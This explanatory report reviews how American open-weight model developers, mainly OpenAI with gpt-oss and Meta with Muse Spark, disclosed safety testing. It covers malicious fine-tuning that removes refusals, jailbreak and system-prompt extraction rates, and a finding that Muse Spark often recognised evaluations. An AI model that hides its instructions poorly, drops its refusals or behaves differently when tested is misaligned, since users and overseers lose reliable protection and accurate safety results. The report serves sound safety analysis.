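# What American developers of open-weight AI models disclosed about safety before release, 2025–2026

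## What a safety document for an open-weight model can show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. With the weights and free software, a person can run the model on their own machines without an account or the developer's knowledge. By contrast, the weights of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models stay on servers, and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API).

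Open source requires more than open weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, uses "open source" only for weights released with their training data and code, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the two categories because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all. Few releases meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The difference matters for safety because outsiders can search published training data for hazardous material, but if they have only the weights, they must infer what the developer left in.

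Developers usually publish a model card with the weights. The card describes the model's training, performance, limits and safety tests. Some developers add a longer technical report. These documents are unusually important for an open-weight model because they record what the developer was willing to say about the risks at the last point when it could still withhold the model.

### What a developer gives up at release

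*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Google is in a similar position with its Gemma family, which had been downloaded one billion times by August 2026, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). If Google stopped distributing Gemma, the existing copies would still work.

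A company that serves a model through an API can also check who its customers are, close the accounts of those who misuse it, and use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. A developer that releases a model's weights can't do any of this for copies that other people run. It may release a separate filter model that screens inputs and outputs, which helps businesses that want a well-behaved chatbot, but a user who intends to misuse the model can run it without the filter.

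Users can also modify an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to clinical notes, but the same procedure can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face, hundreds of them made from gpt-oss. The freedom to modify is also much of the reason people want open weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent researchers do safety work on a system near the frontier that they could not have done through an API alone.

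### The kinds of evidence

The most common safety figure in a model card comes from a refusal test, which measures how often a model declines harmful requests. This tells businesses how the unmodified model will respond to their customers, but not how dangerous the model could be once someone fine-tunes it to comply. Suppose a company releases Model A, which declines 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests, and Model B, which declines 700. A user fine-tunes each on a few hundred examples of obedient answers, after which both decline almost nothing. Model A now gives accurate help with growing a dangerous pathogen, while Model B, which never learned the subject, gives muddled answers that are less useful than what a library offers. Model A's 99% refusal rate was accurate, but it was the more dangerous release from the start because fine-tuning could remove its refusals and leave its knowledge intact.

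A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has the knowledge to help with severe harm, such as biological or chemical weapons or serious cyberattacks. The result is hard to interpret unless the document gives a baseline and says whether the testers got past the model's refusals. A score of 60% on laboratory troubleshooting questions means little without the scores of experts, novices with a search engine, or models that people can already download. A model that refuses every question in a weapons test scores zero, but that score doesn't show what the model can do once a user removes the refusals.

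Adversarial fine-tuning addresses this second problem. The developer trains its own model further, as an attacker would, then repeats the capability tests to estimate how dangerous the released model could become. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. The quality of the estimate depends on the training data, the computing power and the skill of the people imitating the attacker. Even a serious attempt gives something closer to a lower bound than an upper bound, because a later attacker may have better methods.

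Data filtering means removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. It is the most promising built-in safeguard in theory, but its results in practice are mixed. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing it spent on filtering, so readers can't properly compare developers' filters. The statement "we filtered harmful content" could mean that a developer blocked a list of pornographic websites or that it removed most of virology.

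Some developers go further and claim tamper-resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives when users modify the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make this laborious. If they are right, a useful claim of tamper-resistance has to include how many examples and how many hours of computing the testers needed to break the safeguard, because readers cannot check an unqualified claim that it is "robust".

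### Marginal risk and capability thresholds

A test result alone does not settle whether to release a model. Developers also consider marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind for gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, concluded that the result was not "substantially" more dangerous than other existing models, and went ahead with the release.

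The marginal-risk argument is sound as far as it goes, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. Özcan and colleagues object that the standard keeps shifting, and that OpenAI set it internally and applied it without outside oversight. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the most dangerous capability already available, each can pass as a small step, but together they raise that capability by 63%. A marginal-risk argument therefore needs a named baseline, and readers need to know how the models in that baseline became available.

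A capability threshold is the fixed level of a dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework requires more safeguards or forbids release. (A safety framework is the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and which results would stop or limit a release.) For a model on a server, crossing a threshold can mean stricter classifiers and closer monitoring. Those safeguards stop working once the weights are public, so for an open-weight model a threshold comes close to a yes-or-no decision on release. Developers of open-weight models could face that decision soon. Casper and colleagues note that developers of closed models have reported approaching critical thresholds, and cite estimates that open-weight models lag 6 to 12 months behind.

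### The American releases, April 2025 to December 2026

How much this matters for a given model depends on how capable the model is. A common measure of capability is the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which now combines nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters is active for each token (a word or piece of a word), so their size is described by both a total and an active parameter count.

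The main American releases run as follows. Ai2, IBM, Microsoft and smaller startups also published open-weight models in these two years.

- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4 in two versions, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion, each with 17 billion active. By August both ranked below OpenAI's new open model.
- 5 August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, as Hugging Face announced in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Artificial Analysis, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, called the larger one the most intelligent American open-weight model, behind the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B.
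- 3 June 2026: Google added a 12-billion-parameter model to its Gemma 4 family. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, present it as a model for laptops, well below the frontier in size.
- Mid-October 2026: Nvidia enlarged its Nemotron family with models for agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, names Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Bolt has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, going by the name of a repackaged copy, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*.
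- 15 October 2026: Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".
- 16 October 2026: the startup Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion active. Reflection puts it level with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*.
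- 1 December 2026: Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, for coding agents and professional work. The launch report, Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), includes its speed but no capability score.
- December 2026: NVIDIA announced a further set of open models, which it presented as advancing American technology leadership.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, between the releases of Llama 4 and gpt-oss. The plan made American-built open models a stated aim of US policy.

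Chinese developers led the open-weight rankings for most of this time. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed three Chinese models leading the open-weight models on the index: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. The closed leader, GPT-5.5, scored 60. Lambert estimated in October that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would outrank the best Western one, and that the two releases had cut the gap roughly in half. Beam still trailed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where it scored 80.1 against 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Marshall noted that Meta's own score for Muse Spark Open also fell short of the top Chinese models.

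Artificial Analysis revises the tests that make up its index, so scores from different dates cannot be compared directly. Qwen3 235B scored 64 in August 2025, ten points more than the best open models scored the following April, though open models had not become worse. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models with their scores, therefore records the date of each data pull.

These rankings are used in arguments about marginal risk. If the baseline is the best model that anyone can download, and that is a stronger Chinese model, an American developer can claim a small marginal risk with little further evidence. The claim may be true, but a general index cannot establish it, because a model that is worse at command-line work could still be better at virology. Only testing both models on virology would show whether it is.

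### Five questions for every release

Safety documents differ so much in length and format that a direct comparison mostly favors the longer one. Asking the same five questions about every release makes the documents easier to compare.

1. Did the developer test for dangerous capabilities, and against what baseline? A refusal rate does not count as an answer, however high.
2. Did it test the model again after adversarial fine-tuning? If so, the effort it allowed the imitation attacker matters as much as the result.
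3. Did it filter the training data for hazards, and with what evidence? The best evidence would be a comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same hazardous questions.
4. Does it claim that any safeguard survives modification? A developer that openly expects its safeguards to fail is giving downstream users something they can plan around.
5. Who outside the company checked, and was the document out when the weights were? A safety report that appears a month later may be excellent, but by then it can no longer change the decision to release.

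The answer to any of these may be "not disclosed", which does not mean "not done". Companies run tests that they never write up, and they have good reasons to withhold some details of a biological evaluation, since a good set of questions about weapons is itself a hazard. Reflection, for example, introduced Beam on 5 October 2026 without safety results. Help Net Security reported the next day that the model was still in final red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures, and that Reflection planned to publish the results alongside the weights. An omission shows only that outsiders have no result to examine, but that still matters to someone deciding whether to build on a model that nobody can withdraw after release.

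## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing the worst version an attacker could make

OpenAI relied on adversarial fine-tuning to justify releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Before publishing the weights, it trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured how dangerous those copies had become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the release decision and the company's response to outside reviewers.

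### The delay and the models

OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new one on 31 March 2025, according to the news site ActuIA, and postponed it in June because of what he called an unexpected technical breakthrough. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for additional safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Gizmodo quotes him explaining that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the weights on 5 August. Altman did not name the extra tests, so outsiders can't tell which results the delay made possible.

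Both models need little hardware for their ability. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active for each token, and fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The smaller runs on machines with 16 GB. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can browse the web and run code if the user supplies the tools.

OpenAI reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters from its earlier model GPT-4o to remove hazardous material from the pre-training data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. It also roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. Later in training, it taught the models to refuse requests that break its safety policies.

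This refusal training worked well on ordinary requests. gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category of OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests. OpenAI concedes that it no longer learns much from this test, because its recent models all score near the top. On a harder set of longer conversations that resemble real use, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 81.7% of the time for violent wrongdoing and 69.2% for non-violent wrongdoing.

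For a business that builds on the model, the weakest results concern conflicting instructions. A business usually gives a chatbot instructions in a hidden system message, and a user may try to override them. The larger gpt-oss model kept the text of that message hidden in 83.2% of tests, against 99.3% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. When users tried to trick it into a forbidden reply, it avoided giving one 78.0% of the time, against 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI tells developers that they may need to add their own safeguards and should not show users the model's unfiltered intermediate reasoning.

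All of these figures describe the model as OpenAI released it. Wallace and colleagues think the main flaw in developers' harm estimates for earlier open-weight releases was that they relied on such figures.

### The attacker OpenAI imitated

The imagined attacker has machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with a budget in the middle of the seven-figure range could therefore use about as much computing to modify the model as OpenAI used to train it.

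OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to train the model to stop refusing. In this method, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's grader rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and keeping the model's scores on general science questions took only mild tuning of the training settings.

OpenAI then trained the model for capability in two separate branches. In the biology branch, the model learned to use a web browser, because the company's earlier research had found that browsing raised scores on biological-risk tests. The training data combined public biology questions, internal datasets and a synthetic set aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers note that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely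 to have.

To train and test the model's hacking ability, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. It trained the model on the high-school, college and uncategorised exercises and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a browser, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions.

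The researchers did not include a third branch for AI self-improvement, the other category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from the threshold and that a little more training would not close the gap. They also left out gpt-oss-20b because the larger model is more capable. They used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, so their scores differ slightly from those in the model card.

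### The biology results

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts, three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a non-refusing version of o3, its own closed reasoning model. The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had already placed that model below the "High" capability threshold in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

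| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answer) | Above the first, below the second | One point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
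| ProtocolQA, errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below | Significantly above |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer any of them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline. Part of that gain came from new skill, but the model already had much of the knowledge before fine-tuning.

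Finding and fixing errors in laboratory work was harder for every model. ProtocolQA has 108 questions in which a published procedure has gone wrong and the model must explain how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience supplied the baseline, and no model matched the median scientist's score. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench because models might have seen published procedures in training. It asked experts to write down 52 procedures that they had used and that were not available online, and then to introduce errors. No model reached the expert threshold on this test.

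SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran further tests. On its four automated evaluations, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual attacks on the model, and in these it found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether using less biology data had made gpt-oss weaker in biology. They took o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and removed its refusals with the same training. The two models' biology scores were about the same. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, and it tests the halving of the biology datasets more than the filter for hazardous documents. Still, it gives little reason to count the reduction as a safeguard. The researchers suggest that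 attackers may gain little by adding the biology data back, but they did not try it, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the ways an attacker might get better results than they did.

### The hacking results

Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking ability. On the professional capture-the-flag exercises, the specialised model scored slightly higher than the original, within the margin of error, and three points below o3. The researchers also tried other methods, such as training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

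OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero without help. Wallace and colleagues imply some successes when the testers gave hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even then.

The small gain has a plausible explanation. The original model never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals achieved nothing. Browsing rarely helped either, and the model did not try it in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such tasks.

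An attacker can simply try again, however. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and the researchers estimated what more attempts would achieve with the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. A lower value means that a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way, so extra attempts are worth less. The fitted curve reaches 75% of the professional exercises after 367 attempts. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, but a well-funded group that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities on its own machines could afford them. So the low hacking scores are more reassuring about attacks on live systems than about this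 kind of private search.

### The two questions behind the release

OpenAI based its release decision on two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities available from open-weight models.

On the first question, absolute risk, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even when trained with the company's best methods. OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July, but ChatGPT Agent was a closed product whose safeguards OpenAI still controlled.

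The second question was whether the release would add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI gave this marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could not intervene afterwards. It answered no because, on most of the tests, some existing open-weight model matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b. However, OpenAI's accounts differ on which version of gpt-oss the existing models come close to. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI claims that they come close to the fine-tuned version. Wallace and colleagues make the claim for the released version without browsing, and report that the fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open model they tested. They still call the added risk minimal, partly because they did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

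That is a reasonable defence of the overall answer, but TroubleshootingBench is an exception. Both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models. It was also the test least open to suspicion of memorisation and the closest to hands-on laboratory work. OpenAI could more accurately have said that gpt-oss advanced the frontier for open-weight models on one important skill, but remained below experts on it.

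The case for release depends on both answers. If OpenAI had asked only about marginal risk, a dangerous model could have passed because an equally dangerous one was already available. If it had asked only whether the model reached the threshold, a model just below it would have passed even if it was much more capable than anything else people could download.

### What the outside reviewers changed

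SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before release. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and an hour with its researchers. The results they saw came from o4-mini, to which OpenAI had applied the method first.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, updated an outdated virology test and distinguished failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. It also described the assumed attacker more clearly, but postponed estimating the attack's cost.

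OpenAI also lists the three urgent recommendations that it declined, with its reasons:

- One was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little from the rest.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a signal that no other test provided, and considered broader changes to its criteria out of scope for this release.
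- The last was to measure how much an open model could add by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the result would reveal little.

The third refusal is the least convincing. An attacker could use a closed model for most of a project and turn to gpt-oss for the few steps the closed model blocks. OpenAI is right that harmless questions can't measure this well, but that is a reason to write better questions.

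OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted 8. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing more capability out of the model, but only two of its six suggestions for additional evaluations. So METR did more to strengthen the simulated attack than to widen the range of dangers that OpenAI tested for. OpenAI had limited METR to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain.

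OpenAI and METR's most important disagreement is about what "High" means in practice. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model must exceed. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the changes it made, but METR marks this as the one urgent request that OpenAI only partly addressed. When METR raised it again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

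### How much the answer depends on the attacker and the tests

The method estimates what one kind of attacker could do. OpenAI's attempt was probably stronger than most criminals could manage, since few of them have a frontier laboratory's training software. But OpenAI used mid-2025 techniques, relatively small training sets and simple tools. Wallace and colleagues did not build a system to track progress and divide the work among several agents, though they cite research in which models did better at hacking with one. The finding that the model fell short of High will weaken as these methods improve.

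OpenAI's threat model, which assumes an attacker, also excludes some accidents. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could then start from a much better biology model without paying for the training. METR was not asked to consider this case, though it seems at least as likely as an attack by a criminal group with millions of dollars to spend on computing.

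The choice of tests matters even more. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had taken the advice to drop ProtocolQA and had not replaced it, o3 would have passed every expert baseline. TroubleshootingBench strengthens the conclusion because it tests similar skills on new material, and no model passed it either. But ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points in either direction, which is most of the gap between the median and consensus baselines.

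The choice of baseline can also determine whether a model passes. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the 80% scored by combining the experts' most common answers to each question. OpenAI describes its decision as a holistic judgement that considers threat models and safeguards as well as scores. Some judgement is unavoidable, because no set of quiz questions can exactly measure the ability to make a weapon. But METR's request for explicit criteria matters because, without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss missed High narrowly or by a wide margin.

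### The moving baseline

The comparison behind OpenAI's assessment of marginal risk changed during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. SecureBio had already finished its work and did not test them, so this finding relies on OpenAI's own follow-up. Because of the new models, releasing gpt-oss in August appeared to add less risk than it would have a few weeks earlier.

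Counting the new models was not improper, because anyone could use them and ignoring them would have exaggerated the effect of releasing gpt-oss. But when many developers apply the same rule in turn, each release can become the next developer's baseline, and the small steps add up. This can continue without anyone breaking the rule, because it sets no point at which developers must stop. The rule also lets the least cautious capable developer decide how much everyone else may release.

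Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could progressively reach High or critical levels without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. An absolute threshold solves this problem in principle, because it doesn't move when competitors release new models. In practice it works only if the developer sets the threshold in advance and doesn't change it, and OpenAI keeps its biology thresholds private.

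The open-weight models available for comparison have become much more capable since gpt-oss was released. For its 2026 tests of cyber capability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at the time of their release, and planned to add Kimi K3. A developer that asked OpenAI's second question in 2026 would compare its model with these, and could justify releasing a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

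### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI chose the imagined attacker, carried out the attack, selected most of the tests, set the thresholds and decided that the model had stayed below them. It also had a commercial interest in the release. The outside review only partly addresses this problem. METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it did not attempt an overall assessment of the model. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its public statement. It reports that it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from a passage about the missing thresholds. The statement appeared on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the weights were released.

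OpenAI's case for the method is still strong. For an open-weight release, the modified model is the right one to test. Only the developer has the weights before release, and few outsiders could match OpenAI's training methods anyway. The company also published unflattering results, including the weak performance on conflicting instructions and the finding that cutting the biology data had little visible effect. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, later accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for 2026, so academic reviewers have also examined the method.

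Because the weights are open, anyone with enough skill and computing power can also fine-tune gpt-oss and try to beat OpenAI's scores, and people have already made many copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can't test claims about closed models as freely. But these outside tests come too late to affect the release, and the people best able to run them for biology may have good reasons not to publish a success.

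A better arrangement would be for the developer to run the attack, since it has the tools, and for an outside body to hold the thresholds beforehand and compare the results with them. METR makes a similar suggestion, that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before the evaluations begin.

### What the test costs, and whether OpenAI repeated it

Wallace and colleagues give an example of the attacker's budget but do not report what their own work cost. Besides computing power, OpenAI used its internal training software, private biology datasets, o3 to generate flawed procedures, and dozens of scientists to write questions and set baselines. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could afford a comparable effort, but a startup or a non-profit laboratory probably could not repeat all of it for every release.

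A smaller developer could still do a useful part of this testing. Wallace and colleagues report that most of the biology model's improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and less from the specialised data. Removing refusals is the cheaper step, and outsiders routinely do it to open-weight models. A developer with a modest budget could remove its model's refusals, connect the model to a browser, run the public biology tests and compare the scores with those of existing open-weight models. It would miss some of what a rich attacker could achieve, and it would not have OpenAI's private test questions, but it would learn much more than it could from a refusal test. The cost of the full programme is therefore a weak excuse for publishing only refusal rates.

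OpenAI did not repeat the full test for gpt-oss-safeguard, a later open-weight release of gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify content according to a policy the user supplies. In the technical report, OpenAI says it trained them on no additional biological or cybersecurity data and concludes that its earlier worst-case estimates apply to them too. It did test how they behave as chatbots, which is not their purpose, because anyone with the weights could use them that way.

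The shortcut is sensible here because an attacker who wants a biology model gains little by starting from a content classifier when the original gpt-oss is still available. The same reasoning would not apply to a model with new pre-training, or one that OpenAI had fine-tuned on scientific work, because either could have knowledge that the August 2025 tests did not measure.

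## Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Meta released Llama 4 as an open-weight model in April 2025. Its successor, Muse Spark, followed in April 2026, but Meta kept the weights on its own servers. Meta returned to open weights with the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and the very large Muse Spark Open in October. Its longest safety report is about the closed model, Muse Spark. Two of the risk ratings in Muse Glimmer's card come from that report, and Muse Spark Open is a later version of Muse Spark. But some of the safeguards in the report work only while Meta controls the model.

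### The move to closed weights

Critics of Llama 4 alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, which would have inflated its scores. Meta then reorganised its AI labs, according to *Life After Llama*, an article on the company's change of strategy. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer.

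The new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, announced its first model on 8 April 2026 in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. The model powered Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta kept the weights private, which worried developers who had built projects on Llama. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

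### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and is dated 28 April 2026, twenty days after the launch. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, by which Meta means that humans can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. In each area, Meta rates a model as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A high rating means that releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta first rates the model without safeguards, then checks whether the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

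Without safeguards, Muse Spark met the high threshold for chemical and biological risk. Its test results were strong enough that Meta could not rule out the model making a material contribution to an attack.

Some of the tests measured scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which are useful to honest researchers as well as attackers. Others measured what Meta calls bottlenecks, the steps that would otherwise stop or limit a real attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical bottlenecks, 50.0 on the biological ones and 92.0 on practical execution of an attack. The best of the three unnamed open models Meta compared it with scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. So in April 2026 an open model already did better than Muse Spark on the biological bottlenecks and matched it on execution, and Meta still rated Muse Spark high.

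Meta then made the model refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods for signs of a threat. With these safeguards, the deployed system refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons development, and 99.4% on a similar test about chemical agents. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on both tests. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and that it could use Muse Spark in Meta AI.

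That conclusion does not apply to an open-weight release, because Meta could not monitor people who run the model themselves, and those people could train it to stop refusing requests.

The cybersecurity result was more reassuring because it rested mainly on Muse Spark's lack of hacking ability. The model solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on the first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. On CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, Muse Spark scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Muse Spark solved none of the ten challenges in a third benchmark, CyScenarioBench. Meta rated both the cyber risk and the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower. For the cyber risk, it also cited refusals and misuse monitoring as protection.

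Meta also published unflattering results. Automated attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break its content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had previously tested. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, which could make safety results misleading. Meta found that this awareness had affected Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision.

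The earlier cyber rating did not hold for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, which could use tools and which Meta offered to outside developers through an API. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, states that Meta could not rule out high risk before safeguards in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Meta later opened the version after 1.1.

### What Meta's framework requires for open weights

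Meta assessed Muse Spark under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the Frontier AI Framework. When Meta checks a closed model's safeguards under this version, it assumes an attacker who can only send requests but uses the best available methods for getting around refusals. For an open-weight release, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model.

The same assumption applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it commits to first training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its ability. OpenAI did the same kind of adversarial fine-tuning on gpt-oss. The framework states that Meta "will" do this fine-tuning, but only that it "may" use several other techniques.

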